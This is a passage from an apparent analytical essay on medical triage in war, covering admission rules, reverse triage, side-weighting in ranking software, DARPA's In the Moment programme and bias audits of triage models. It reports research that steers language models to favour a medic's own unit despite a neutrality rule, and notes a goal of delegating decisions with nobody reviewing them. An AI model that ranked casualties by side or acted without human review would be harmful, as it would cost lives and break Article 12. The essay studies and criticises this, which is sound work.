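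The two groups reasoned similarly. Both wanted to save as many people as possible, accepted that some patients would get less than the best care, and rejected social criteria in favour of medical ones. The military doctors added that the tactical situation and their own protection come before any medical act in combat. This limits when and where they can treat, but does not determine which patient they should prefer. Gross treats comradeship as a possible reason for preference, whereas these doctors described it as an emotional burden. One said that treating somebody in the same uniform, with whom you had eaten, was a different strain from treating strangers after a motorway crash.

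All 26 doctors interviewed would stop a patient's intensive care when resources ran out if the patient's prospects no longer justified it. They insisted that the decision must rest on that patient's own prognosis. Germany's parliament had banned such withdrawals of care in 2022, but in September 2025, after the interviews, the Constitutional Court struck down the law because the federal legislature had no power to make it.

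The study cannot settle the dispute about necessity. The sample was small, people interested in triage were more likely to take part, and Seelig and colleagues report no findings on enemy wounded or on returning soldiers to duty. A doctor who rejects "social criteria" in general might still hesitate when choosing between a comrade and a prisoner with similar wounds. At most, the interviews suggest that military training does not by itself make doctors favour a different ethics of triage.

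### Sorting patients at the gate

Armies routinely rank people by identity when deciding whom their hospitals will admit. The admission criteria, called medical rules of eligibility, apply before a triage officer or any triage software sees the patient.

Planners first define the "population at risk", the people they have designed and staffed the hospital to treat. These are usually the force's own personnel and some named groups, such as UN police on a peacekeeping mission. As Bricknell and colleagues explain, planners should also find out what local hospitals can do and arrange transfers with them. Guards carry out a security check on anyone who arrives at the gate, because attackers have used ambulances and sick patients as cover. Clinical staff then determine whether the person belongs to the population at risk.

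The hospital normally admits an outsider only if life, limb or eyesight is in danger and no suitable civilian care is available. Staff send other outsiders to local services, with occasional exceptions when the hospital has room. Once they accept an emergency patient, they must treat that person according to clinical need and available resources, like anyone else. They also plan to transfer the patient to the local system as soon as clinically possible.

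The coalition in Iraq and Afghanistan had stricter rules for civilians. According to Gross, a civilian in danger of losing life, limb or eyesight could be admitted only if coalition forces did not need the bed and coalition action had directly caused the injury. The United States had only 274 beds for 150,000 troops in Iraq between 2006 and 2008. Some commanders admitted other civilians when they had space, partly to win local goodwill. But in Afghanistan in 2011, the commander of one forward surgical team approved treatment for civilians hurt in a recent battle and refused it to those with disease or work injuries.

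Under these rules, C's place in the queue could depend on who fired the shot. If a coalition bullet hit the child and a bed is free, the hospital admits C, who ranks second. If an insurgent's bullet caused the same wound, C may never enter the hospital, and the software will rank only B, D and A. The hospital admits B because wounded prisoners are entitled to the same care as the coalition's own soldiers. The software would rank those three patients impartially but leave out a child with a stronger medical claim than D.

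Gross accepts that an army may owe money to civilians it injures by accident, but thinks scarce medical care should be allocated by need, whatever the cause of the wound. The case for having some eligibility rules is stronger than the case for a rule based on the cause of the wound. A hospital that fills every bed with long-term patients cannot admit new casualties, and a force that takes over all local care may weaken the hospitals that will remain after it leaves.

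Bricknell (2026), in *Clinical Partnering*, applies the second argument to a dispute in Afghanistan. A coalition helicopter crew broke the rules by taking an injured Afghan policeman to the coalition hospital, because the Afghan military hospital was worse. Bricknell, a former head of the British military medical services, thinks the rules can be ethical even if some patients do worse as a result. Afghan staff needed patients in order to improve, and coalition clinicians were working beside them. But he wants the rules to let crews divert in an extreme emergency, the reasons for the rules to be in writing, and senior officers to consider an outside ethical review. These safeguards matter because the rules give the policeman worse care mostly for the benefit of later patients, which isn't medically neutral even if the choice is made at admission.

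### Reverse triage as an instruction to software

The arguments in this section rank the four casualties differently. If all four had to wait, 2.27 would be expected to survive. The last column adds to that number the gain from treating the first-ranked casualty without delay.

| Rule | Order | Expected survivors if the first gets the surgical place |
|---|---|---|
| Medical gain | B, C, D, A | 2.77 |
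| Comrades first, unless a stranger's need is far greater | D, B, C, A | 2.57 |
| Return to duty first, then medical gain | A, B, C, D | 2.29 |
| Return to duty first, then own side | A, D, B, C | 2.29 |

Reverse triage moves A from last to first and lowers the expected number of survivors by 0.48. It does not help D, who will be away from the fighting for a long time whatever happens. A commander who also wants D treated before B and C is adding a preference for one side that the need for soldiers this week does not justify.

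A programmer could not produce either of the last two orders from medical data alone. The software would need an estimate of how much sooner immediate treatment would return each soldier to duty. The tools that estimate bleeding or the need for surgery do not provide this. Suppose that A would be back in three days with the surgical place and in five without it. The place then buys two days of duty, and a simple score would be:

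priority = gain in survival + (w × days of duty gained)

Here w is the value of one day's duty, measured in lives. A scores 0.02 + 2w and B scores 0.50, so A goes first only if w exceeds 0.24. Somebody would have to decide that one day of a soldier's service is worth almost a quarter of a life. If A needs only a dressing and would be back in three days either way, treating A first gains no days of duty, so no value of w puts A first.

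A cruder instruction would give priority to anyone who could return to duty within 72 hours. It would be easier to program and would not need a value for w, but it would give A the surgical place even when that did not speed up A's return. It would also hide from the people applying it that lives were being traded for days of duty.

The programmer would also need to know what situation switches the rule on, which soldiers count, whether a scarce specialist counts for more than a rifleman, and when the normal order of treatment resumes. Neither the programmer nor the manufacturer has the authority to settle these questions, and a medic with four casualties has no time to. A commander responsible for the operation would have to settle them, after medical and legal advice, and would be ordering a departure from Article 12. Poole could decide for himself what "the best military advantage" meant,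 but a program would need a figure or a cutoff. The order would have to specify one in writing, along with the date, the area covered and an expiry time.

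## Can an algorithm be made to rank casualties without regard to side?

Ranking casualties by medical gain takes very little arithmetic. The software multiplies each person's gain from prompt care by a weight, if its designers have set one, and sorts the results from highest to lowest:

priority = k × (survival if treated now − survival if delayed)

If the weight k is 1 for everybody, side plays no part in this step. Suppose the designers give their own army's soldiers a higher k and leave everyone else at 1. In the running example, D, one of their own soldiers, gains 0.30 from the surgical place, while C, the child, gains 0.35 and B, the enemy soldier, gains 0.50. D therefore moves ahead of C once k exceeds 0.35 ÷ 0.30, or about 1.17, and ahead of B once k exceeds 0.50 ÷ 0.30, or about 1.67.

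| Weight on own soldiers | Order | Expected survivors, one surgical place | Expected survivors, two places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, C, D, A | 2.77 | 3.12 |
| 1.2 | B, D, C, A | 2.77 | 3.07 |
| 2 | D, B, C, A | 2.57 | 3.07 |
| 30 | D, A, B, C | 2.57 | 2.59 |

With a weight of 1.2, B still gets the only place, but if a second opens, D gets it instead of the child. A, who has the light wound, ranks above B only when k exceeds 25, and never ranks above D, because the weight multiplies both soldiers' gains. This weight alone therefore cannot produce reverse triage.

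Article 12 allows no weight other than 1. An explicit weight is easy to find for anyone who can read the code. But side can also affect the two survival estimates without appearing anywhere in the code.

### How side enters without a weight

Survival models usually learn from the records of earlier patients and use whatever helps predict who lived. Deleting nationality from those records does little to hide it if other details reveal it. A camera can show a uniform or body armour that identifies a casualty's army, and a medic's spoken report may mention that the casualty needs an interpreter.

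Designers can't just remove armour from the data, because a chest plate changes which wounds are likely. But in an army's own records, the soldiers wearing that armour may also have reached a surgeon sooner than prisoners did. A model trained on these records could learn that people without the armour often die even after surgery. If this lowered B's estimated survival with treatment from 0.80 to 0.58, B's gain would fall to 0.28 and B would drop from first place to third. The estimate would be wrong, because B has already reached the surgical team and will not face the delay that killed earlier prisoners.

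Sensors create a similar problem. AMSUS's *Enhancing Remote Battlefield Medicine Through Real Time Augmented Reality Tele Mentorship*, a conference session on special operations medicine, links wearable monitors and secure data transmission to "dynamic triage". D's monitor may show twenty minutes of narrowing pulse pressure, while B arrives without a monitor and a medic takes one reading that happens to look normal. If the software fills the gap with an average patient's figures, it might put B's chance of surviving a delay at 0.55 instead of 0.30. B's gain would then be 0.25, which again ranks B third. This can happen even if the model is equally accurate for everyone with complete data. Medical records add to the imbalance, since an army knows the blood group and history of its own soldiers but not those of prisoners or local children.

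Evacuation is harder to deal with because the estimates may be correct. An army might fly D home after surgery but transfer C to a local hospital with few staff. Suppose a fifth of the children who would otherwise have survived die there. C's chance of survival then falls from 0.75 to 0.60 with prompt surgery and from 0.40 to 0.32 without it, so C's gain from surgery falls to 0.28, just below D's. The software would rank D ahead of C on accurate figures, but those figures would depend on the army's own rules about who may fly.

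Designers could avoid this by estimating survival only until patients leave the surgical team's care, or by assuming that everyone gets the same onward care. The ranking would then leave out a real difference in who is likely to live. That drawback seems worth accepting, because otherwise an army could restrict later care by nationality, and the resulting lower chance of survival would count as a medical reason to rank those patients lower.

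### DARPA's In the Moment programme

Software that copies a medic's judgement can also copy the medic's preference for one side. DARPA (2022) announced its In the Moment programme on the premise that military decisions often have no single right answer, and that two experienced leaders may decide differently in the same situation. Researchers would therefore measure how closely an algorithm matched a trusted person, which the programme calls alignment. DARPA (2023) suggested that the attributes to match might include the principles or values used to prioritise care.

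In *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024), the programme's first manager, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to the software. DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024) describes the aim as algorithms that people trust to make decisions independently, for instance in battlefield triage.

In a typical experiment, a medic responds to short scenarios, and the researchers infer how strongly the medic holds each attribute and set the software to a similar level. The medic then reviews decisions made by several unnamed decision-makers, rates how trustworthy each one is, and says which one should take over similar decisions.

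Early results were mixed. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) first scored ten people on willingness to deny care, concern for quality of life and priority for mission success, which is close to the military necessity that Article 12 excludes. In a later test with 32 participants, including military medics, nurses and emergency physicians, alignment did not predict trust. In a third study, alignment on a preference for saving the most lives predicted trust, but alignment on quality of life did not. Both predicted trust after the researchers rescored the data with a new method, but they adopted that method after seeing the results, which makes this weaker evidence than a planned test.

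Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, recruited 263 civilians online, none with medical training. Participants had 1.87 times the odds of giving a higher trust rating when the software had made the same choice as they had. Agreement and trust correlated at 0.15 in one group of participants and 0.22 in the other. Agreement can apparently raise trust among people who cannot judge whether the shared choice was medically sound.

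*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports the evaluation most directly relevant to whether an algorithm can rank casualties without regard to side. The evaluation covered four attributes.

| Attribute | What it measures | Relation to Article 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation focus | Priority according to a patient's association with the medic's own unit | Not a medical reason |
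| Merit focus | Priority according to a patient's moral responsibility for the situation | Not a medical reason |
| Personal safety | How far medics put their own safety first when in danger | Limits when care is possible, not whom to prefer |
| Search or stay | Looking for more casualties rather than treating those already found | May rest on medical reasons |

The researchers recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and analysed results from 64. Their slides are undated but probably come from August 2026. Neighbouring files, such as the one by Lagazzi and colleagues, come from the 2026 Military Health System Research Symposium, which Kitware's *2026 Military Health System Research Symposium (MHSRS)* (2026) lists for 3 to 6 August.

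The aligned software matched its targets better than the baseline, which had no target. This held for all four attributes, for combinations of attributes, and with different underlying language models. But alignment predicted trust only weakly, with a correlation of 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several at once. Squaring those figures suggests that alignment accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust.

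When participants had to choose between the aligned software and the baseline, they chose the aligned software 85 per cent of the time. This is compatible with the weak correlation, because a person may rate two systems almost equally and still regularly prefer the one whose decisions are slightly closer to their own. Participants were choosing between two pieces of software, so the figure does not mean that medics would hand over 85 per cent of their decisions. Neither result shows that patients would do better.

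Kitware, an American software company that built some of the programme's decision-makers, has described the programme's 85 per cent target in two ways. Its *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) presents the target as the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI. Its *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* presents it as a preference for aligned systems over baseline ones, up from 60 per cent. The second description fits the experiment better.

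The British trial with DARPA took place in Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, it examined whether medics would prioritise someone from a similar military background when injuries were comparable, and whether they would treat an injured attacker or the victim first. The participants reviewed the decisions of a "medic" and learned only after the exercise that it was AI. Dstl's account, from March 2026, gives no results.

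The programme's second phase, which began in April 2025, extended the work to cyber defence, where the competing aims are to keep data confidential, intact and available. Kitware describes the phase's goal as "human-off-the-loop" delegation, in which nobody reviews each decision. DARPA's *In the Moment* now calls the software "super intelligence" and still lists medicine among the high-stakes fields it considers.

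### Setting a language model's preferences

Much of this software uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Medical Triage Alignment dataset to test whether such models can be made to follow a given person's priorities. Its 62 written scenarios cover six attributes, including fairness and moral desert. Moral desert means rewarding good conduct and punishing bad. Fairness, which means that nobody counts for more because of group membership, identity or past actions, is close to medical impartiality.

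The researchers instructed each model to show a high or low level of one attribute. In their best method, they also sampled five answers under the desired instruction and five under its opposite, counting the first five in favour of the options chosen and the other five against. They measured how often the model chose the answer labelled with the requested level. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, this rose from 49 to 83 per cent for high targets and from 51 to 86 per cent for low ones. Fairness was the hardest attribute to set in one of their analyses, but they acknowledge that this result is less reliable because only six scenarios tested it.

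In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on the same dataset. They averaged accuracy over high and low targets, so a model that gave the same answer to both would score 50 per cent. Four general models averaged between 66 and 75 per cent when told which attribute to follow. Kaleido-XXL, a model built to judge how values apply to a situation, had the best average, 82.6 per cent, but scored exactly 50 per cent on fairness, the attribute closest to impartiality. A high average therefore does not guarantee that users can set a model's fairness.

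In one example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are worse. With no target set, the model chose to treat the thief first because of the injuries. When the target was high moral desert, it chose the other person, citing greater "moral merit". The researchers note that they did not link their results to any clinical outcome.

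In *DecisionFlow*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found frequent errors in the original dataset, so they revised and expanded it to 200 cases. Their instruction for low fairness allows the software to favour members of its own group or unit, people of high status and people hurt while acting virtuously. In their method, a language model lists the relevant features of each option and gives each a weight. The software drops features with very low weights, adds up the rest and chooses the option with the highest total.

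With GPT-4o, this method reached 90.5 per cent accuracy for high targets and 68 per cent for low ones. With no target, it gave the "high" answer 85.5 per cent of the time. These averages cover all six attributes, so they do not show how often GPT-4o was fair. People who checked the steps found the most mistakes in the weighting and filtering, where the software would have to discard information about a casualty's side. Chen and colleagues also list age among the features that a fair medic should ignore, although a child's age is medically relevant when it affects survival.

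In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) at Kitware show a language model five similar examples, then have it score every option on each attribute. A distance formula, rather than the model, then selects the option whose scores are nearest to the target. They tested the method on moral questions from an internet forum and on ratings of chatbot answers, not on triage.

*Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage* (Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to battlefield scenarios and improved the average alignment score by 31 per cent over the baseline. In one example, a medic must choose between treating a soldier from the medic's own unit with substantial internal injuries and an enemy with a severe puncture wound in the thigh. The rules of engagement require neutral treatment of American and other casualties.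 With no target set, the model chose the enemy and cited those rules. The researchers then set "ingroup bias" (which corresponds to affiliation focus) to 90 out of 100. The model scored treating the comrade at 100 and treating the enemy at 0. The software chose the comrade because 100 was closer to the target, even though the neutrality rule was still in the scenario.

### Should the software match its medic?

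An algorithm matched to a medic who favours comrades reproduces that partiality. It also removes a safeguard, because the medic is unlikely to object when the software does the same. If several aid stations used that medic's profile, one person's preference would become policy at all of them without any commander having ordered it.

The programme's premise also fits some attributes better than others. Experienced medics can reasonably disagree about whether to search for more casualties or stay with those they have found. They may also disagree about whether a casualty's affiliation should affect priority, but Article 12 has already settled that question.

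However, a preference is easier to control once someone has measured it. Medics had such preferences long before software, as shown by the workshop participants who gave the chest tube to the American soldier. McVay and colleagues found that scores from their written scenarios predicted people's evacuation decisions and the order in which they treated casualties in virtual reality. An army could use the same assessment to train medics, or to decide whose judgement its software should copy. Measuring affiliation focus in an experiment breaks no rule, and DARPA has attached specialists in law and philosophy to the programme.

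*From Talk to Triage* argues that developers should identify the values that suit a context before building software to follow them. In military triage, the law is part of that context. Developers could reasonably let medics set "search or stay", but they should prevent users from adding affiliation or merit to the ranking. This matters because ALIGN, an open-source research program, lets a user change the values it targets with a single setting.

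Locking out affiliation means removing it from the distance calculation, so that only medical considerations remain. Setting its target to zero has a different effect. If treating the comrade scores 100 and treating the enemy scores 0, a target of zero selects the enemy every time, even if the comrade is dying and the enemy has a sprained ankle. In the ranking formula, removing affiliation corresponds to k = 1, since k = 0 would put an army's own soldiers last.

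Developers could also match the software to a written triage protocol instead of a person. Such protocols typically sort people by signs such as breathing, pulse and response to commands, and do not consider which side they are on. This makes them a better standard of impartiality than one medic's habits, although their categories would probably leave B, C and D tied. Test cases could use synthetic patients. Kitware's *2025 Military Health System Research Symposium (MHSRS)* (2025) describes a simulator, Pulse, that generates synthetic patient data and helps to train AI systems for triage with limited resources.

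### Changing only the casualty's side

Researchers who study bias in hospital triage copy a patient's record, change one personal characteristic and check whether the software's answer changes. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) used 12 versions of each emergency patient's record, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial categories. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) changed the patient's gender and first name together, then each separately to find out which mattered.

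Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so testers need to measure this random variation before testing for bias. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) ran ten models five times on 352 cases. Seven gave the same answers every time, but one was consistent across all five runs in fewer than 4 per cent of cases. A changed answer from that model would be very weak evidence of bias.

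An army could test for side in the same way:

1. Take a large set of casualties and label each in turn as an own soldier, an ally, an enemy and a civilian, keeping the wounds, vital signs and history identical.
2. Rank them in small groups several times without changing anything, to measure the random variation.
3. Swap the labels within each group and rank again.
4. Count the changes that exceed the random variation, and record which side lost places.

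The running example shows why the full order matters. With a weight of 1.2 on own soldiers, the order is B, D, C, A. If testers swap the labels of B and D, B, who has abdominal bleeding, is labelled an own soldier and scores 0.60. The child still scores 0.35, and D, who has a chest wound, scores 0.30. The child moves ahead of D although nobody's injuries have changed. A test that recorded only who came first would miss this, because B ranks first both times.

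A test with these four casualties could not detect a weight of 1.1, because D's wound would score 0.33, still below the child's. Testers would need many pairs with similar gains. They could then estimate the weight, even if nobody had written one into the code, by measuring how large a medical difference cancels out a change of label.

The same 2026 audit, *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, counts a shift as "potential bias" only if it has no clinical justification. A casualty's side might carry medical information if the two armies used different munitions, but designers could then enter the munition and leave out the side. The audit also treats a shift towards lower urgency as generally more dangerous than one towards higher urgency. In a ranking, both directions matter because every casualty who moves up pushes another down.

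If the software recognises an enemy by proxies such as uniform or language, changing only the word "enemy" may not affect the ranking, and the system will pass the test despite its bias. Testers could swap each proxy separately, as *EQUITRIAGE* did with names, but changing all of them at once produces implausible people, such as a prisoner with five years of the captor's medical records. For sensors, testers could instead delete from a friendly soldier's record everything that a prisoner's would lack and see how far the soldier drops in the ranking. They would also have to switch the evacuation options and repeat the whole audit for every setting that a user can choose.

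Even then, the audit would show only that the software treats identical data alike. It would not show whether the survival estimates are accurate for enemy soldiers and children, and it would miss anyone the eligibility rules had excluded from the ranking.

A medic could set aside an impartial ranking to favour a comrade. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) offers a way to look for such favouritism. The researchers trained a language model to reproduce the decisions of human triage staff, then swapped the patients' sex in the records and compared the model's predictions. An army could train a model on its medics' past decisions and swap the casualties' side instead, if its records included enough prisoners and civilians for the model to learn how medics had treated them.

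## Do the models work as well on enemy soldiers, civilians and children?

Software that treats identical records alike can still be wrong more often about some groups than about others. Its accuracy has two parts. Discrimination is how well a model separates patients who have a problem, such as severe bleeding, from those who don't. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the problem than to a random patient without it. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Calibration is how well the estimated risks match the actual rates, so that about 30 of every 100 patients given a 30 per cent risk have the problem. Halving every estimate from a well-calibrated model would make its calibration poor but leave its discrimination unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order. Ranking by medical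 gain needs both, because it subtracts one probability from another.

Models tend to do best on patients like those they learned from. *Artificial intelligence in trauma care*, a 2026 review, describes 25 machine-learning models for predicting bleeding or transfusion. Some had an AUC above 0.9, but most of the studies had no external validation, which means testing a model on patients from other places or periods. *Use of artificial intelligence to support prehospital traumatic injury care*, a 2024 survey of research, found that 61 per cent of studies focused on American data and 59 per cent covered only adults.

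### Why a model may fail on a new group

A healthy six-year-old has a faster heart rate and lower blood pressure than an adult, so a model fitted to adults may overestimate the child's risk of bleeding. Children can also keep their blood pressure up until they have lost a lot of blood, so the model can underestimate the risk in a child who is bleeding heavily.

Injuries also differ between groups. Civilian trauma patients in rich countries mostly have blunt injuries from falls and car crashes, whereas bullets and fragments cause most war wounds. Body armour protects the chest and abdomen, so a soldier who survives an explosion may be bleeding mainly from the limbs while an unprotected civilian nearby is bleeding internally. Delay also changes what vital signs mean. A normal pulse six hours after a wound is more reassuring than one after twenty minutes, because the casualties who bled fastest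 have already died. Malnutrition or untreated illness may leave a patient less able to withstand an injury.

Missing data can make these problems worse. In the Field AI Triage study, Lagazzi and colleagues filled gaps in the records with median values, which can hide bleeding in a casualty who arrives without a monitor. Those medians came from 391 patients, 340 of them male, and the researchers warn that studying mostly military-age men limits how far their results apply to others.

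In a civilian study, a triage model performed much worse on penetrating injuries than on blunt ones. Biesboer, Pokrzywa and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective validation of a hospital triage predictive model to decrease undertriage*, tested an app that predicts whether an injured adult will need an emergency procedure within six hours. They trained it on 14,421 patients, only 7.6 per cent of whom had penetrating injuries, and tested it on 2,476 others at four American hospitals and one in the Middle East. Undertriage, which means failing to call the full trauma team for someone who needs it, was 9.1 per cent overall (95 per cent confidence interval 7.6 to 10.9), but 8.8 per cent for blunt injuries and 31.2 per cent for penetrating ones. Some of this gap may arise because penetrating wounds need emergency procedures more often. But the AUC, which does not depend on how common such procedures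 are, also fell from 0.78 to 0.67.

Models sometimes work well outside the country where they were trained, at least when both countries have wealthy health systems and ambulances that arrive quickly. AABB's *AI Model May Help Identify Trauma Patients Requiring Prehospital Transfusion* (2026) reports that a model trained in the United States reached an AUC of about 0.87 in more than 54,000 patients in Europe and Canada. It outperformed the shock index, an older measure that divides heart rate by systolic (upper) blood pressure. An aid station that receives malnourished children with blast wounds several hours late is a much harder test.

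### The patients behind APPRAISE-HRI

APPRAISE-HRI, the US Army's app for assessing bleeding risk, has been externally validated on 5,895 trauma patients aged 18 to 90, according to an FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics, a firm that works on device approvals. Their vital signs came from eight sites that recorded them on the way to hospital and from one emergency department. The researchers used the first risk level the app gave each patient.

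The main results are likelihood ratios, which compare how often the app gives a risk level to bleeding patients and to everyone else. It put 261 of the 543 bleeding patients (48 per cent) and 374 of the 5,352 others (7 per cent) in level III. Dividing the first share by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 6.88.

| Risk level | Bleeding patients | Other patients | Likelihood ratio (95% confidence interval) | Chance of bleeding if 10% of casualties are bleeding | Chance if 30% are |
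|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, low | 25 | 1,347 | 0.18 (0.12–0.26) | 2% | 7% |
| II, average | 257 | 3,631 | 0.70 (0.63–0.76) | 7% | 23% |
| III, high | 261 | 374 | 6.88 (6.04–7.84) | 43% | 75% |

The last two columns follow from the ratios. If 10 per cent of casualties are bleeding, the odds are 10 to 90, or 0.111. Multiplying by 6.88 gives odds of 0.764 for a casualty with a high flag, which is a 43 per cent probability of bleeding (0.764 ÷ 1.764). If 30 per cent are bleeding, the probability for a casualty with the same flag is 75 per cent.

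These are good results for software that reads only heart rate and blood pressure. The levels are further apart in risk than the "half" and "double" the average that the Army magazine describes. But 282 of the 543 bleeding patients did not get a high flag (level III), so a medic who evacuated only level III casualties would leave just over half of the bleeding patients behind.

The table also shows how an app that distinguishes bleeding patients from others equally well in two groups can still mislead medics about one of them. Suppose armour has protected the soldiers at an aid station, so only 10 per cent of them are bleeding, compared with 30 per cent of the local civilians. A soldier at level II and a civilian at level I have the same 7 per cent chance of bleeding, but anyone who ranked patients by level would put the soldier first. To avoid this, the medic or the software would have to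 start from a higher risk for people without armour.

The developers trained the app on about 2,000 civilian casualties, according to HJF, the foundation that supported the research. Lagasse adds that the data came from ground and air ambulances and from the emergency department of Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. The development study, *APPRAISE-HRI* (2023), used 1,659 patients, of whom 198 were bleeding, and found a likelihood ratio of 5.75 for the high level, with a wide confidence interval of 3.57 to 7.93. The Defense Health Agency reports that all nine sites in the later validation were in the United States and that a statistician from Boston University did the analysis separately from the developers. The FDA's summary does not give the number of soldiers among the 5,895 patients in that validation, but the patients were aged up to 90 and on their way to American hospitals,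 so most must have been civilians.

The app's stated purpose is to help military staff screen US service members after an injury. This means its developers tested it largely on people it is not meant for. The FDA requires test data for this type of device to represent the intended patients, and the agency accepted these data. That decision is defensible because young adults were within the tested age range and adults respond to blood loss in much the same way whether or not they serve in the military. The summary also reports that the app performed consistently across age groups, injury types and sites.

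The one exception the summary names is the app's ability to confirm bleeding in patients with penetrating injuries. It attributes this mainly to the small number of such patients, but in war they are the majority. Of the 391 mass-casualty patients that Lagazzi and colleagues studied, only 10 had purely blunt injuries. The evidence is therefore weakest for the wounds that medics will see most often, including among American soldiers.

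In the running example, the stated purpose covers A and D, if their army is American, but not the enemy soldier B or the child C. Whatever the legal effect of using the app on B and C, it raises different medical concerns for each. B is an adult whose body probably responds to bleeding much as D's does, so the main risks for B are missing readings and a longer delay before care. C is twelve years younger than the youngest patient in the validation, and the algorithm cannot correct for this because it does not take age as an input.

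### Children in Iraq and Afghanistan

Simple trauma scores have been better tested on war-wounded children than machine-learned models have. One such score is the shock index, which is heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure. In adults, a value above 0.9 is a warning sign. A frightened six-year-old with a heart rate of 110 and a systolic pressure of 100 would have an index of 1.1 without losing any blood, so paediatricians use higher cutoffs for younger children. Civilian studies found that this age-adjusted version predicted transfusion and death better than the adult cutoff.

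Cuenca, Borgman and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of the age-adjusted shock index for pediatric casualties*, tried to confirm those findings in war. They used the US Department of Defense Trauma Registry, which covers patients treated at American military hospitals. Between January 2007 and January 2016 it included 3,439 children from Iraq and Afghanistan, 3,145 of whom had both heart rate and systolic blood pressure recorded. Of these, 502 needed a massive transfusion and 226 died before discharge. The table gives the errors in predicting massive transfusion. The study published no confidence intervals for these errors, so the table uses approximate ones calculated from the group sizes.

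| Age | Cutoff | Children who needed a massive transfusion | Share of them missed (approximate 95% interval) | False alarms among the other children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1.2 | 65 | 27% (16–38) | 65% |
| 4–6 | 1.2 | 91 | 37% (27–47) | 40% |
| 7–12 | 1.0 | 211 | 20% (15–25) | 43% |
| 13–17 | 0.9 | 126 | 23% (16–30) | 38% |

In C's age group, the index missed more than a third of the children who needed a massive transfusion and raised a false alarm for two fifths of the rest. Adjusting for age raised the AUC in this group only slightly, from 0.55 to 0.62. A higher cutoff of 1.4 would have cut the false alarm rate to 23 per cent but missed 48 per cent of the children who needed a massive transfusion.

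Cuenca and colleagues see some use in the index for ruling out a massive transfusion, because at least 87 per cent of the children below the cutoff in each age group did not need one. In the 4–6 group, however, the figure was 89 per cent for children below the cutoff and 84 per cent for the whole group. A medic who assumed that no child in that group needed a massive transfusion would have been right almost as often without the index.

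The researchers suspect that the wounds explain most of the failure. Civilian doctors developed the index for blunt injuries, and in the civilian studies that included gunshot wounds, most were from handguns. In the registry, explosions injured 60 per cent of the children who needed a massive transfusion, and the gunshot wounds usually came from more powerful weapons. The records also did not show when staff took the vital signs, so some readings may have followed treatment. The researchers therefore used each child's highest heart rate and lowest blood pressure, which might have added false alarms.

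Another score gave much better results. Borgman, Maegele and colleagues (2011), in *Pediatric trauma BIG score*, built it from the records of children treated at US military facilities in Iraq and Afghanistan between 2002 and 2009. It combines three measurements. Base deficit shows how acidic the blood has become, the international normalised ratio (INR) shows how slowly it clots, and the Glasgow Coma Scale (GCS) measures consciousness from 3 to 15:

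BIG = base deficit + (2.5 × INR) + (15 − GCS)

A child with a base deficit of 8, an INR of 2 and a GCS of 10 scores 8 + 5 + 5 = 18. A further formula converts the score into a predicted risk of death:

risk of death = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), where x = (0.2 × BIG) − 5.208

For this child the risk is about 17 per cent. A score of 26 gives 50 per cent.

The score's AUC was 0.89 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.83 to 0.95) in the 707 war-injured children and 0.89 (0.87 to 0.92) in 1,101 German children, 96.6 per cent of whom had blunt injuries. Borgman and colleagues found no significant difference between predicted and observed deaths in either group, even though the two populations were very different. The children in Iraq and Afghanistan had probably waited longer for care, and more of them were presumably malnourished. The score may have worked in both places because acidity, clotting and consciousness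 reflect the harm already done more directly than a pulse does.

Caution is still needed, partly because only 707 of the 1,995 children in the registry for the period had the necessary vital signs and laboratory results. Doctors may not have ordered blood tests for children who seemed well or were already dying. The excluded children died about as often as those included (8.5 per cent against 8.9 per cent), but they had fewer penetrating injuries and more burns. Only 63 of the included children died, too few to detect moderate calibration errors. A medic would also need a portable blood analyser, although it could produce the results within two minutes.

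The BIG score estimates the risk of death under the care those children received. Neither it nor the shock index estimates survival after a delay, so even an accurate score would not show how much C would benefit from the only surgical place.

### Enemy soldiers and civilians in the records

The Department of Defense Trauma Registry is the obvious place to test models on other groups, because many of its patients were not American. By its own description, it is the largest source of military trauma data in the world, with more than 80,000 injury events by April 2018. *An analysis of casualties presenting to military emergency departments* (Schauer, Naylor and colleagues, 2019) covers 28,222 casualties between 2007 and 2016. US military personnel made up 41.3 per cent, the host countries' forces 24.1 per cent and humanitarian patients, broadly local civilians, 20.4 per cent. Most of the rest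 were coalition troops and contractors. *An Analysis of 13 Years of Prehospital Combat Casualty Care* (Schauer, Naylor and colleagues, 2022) covers only patients with some record of care before hospital. Its 28,950 cases included 10,182 US military casualties, 9,637 local civilians and 3,053 children.

Neither breakdown has a category for enemy wounded, although American hospitals treated prisoners throughout both wars. In the 2019 analysis, prisoners may be among the 127 people listed as "other", among the humanitarian patients, or missing from the data. None of the tests described in this section reports an error rate for enemy soldiers. None includes patients from Ukraine or Gaza, where weapons and evacuation times may differ from those in the registry. There is therefore no direct measure of how often the software would be wrong about B.

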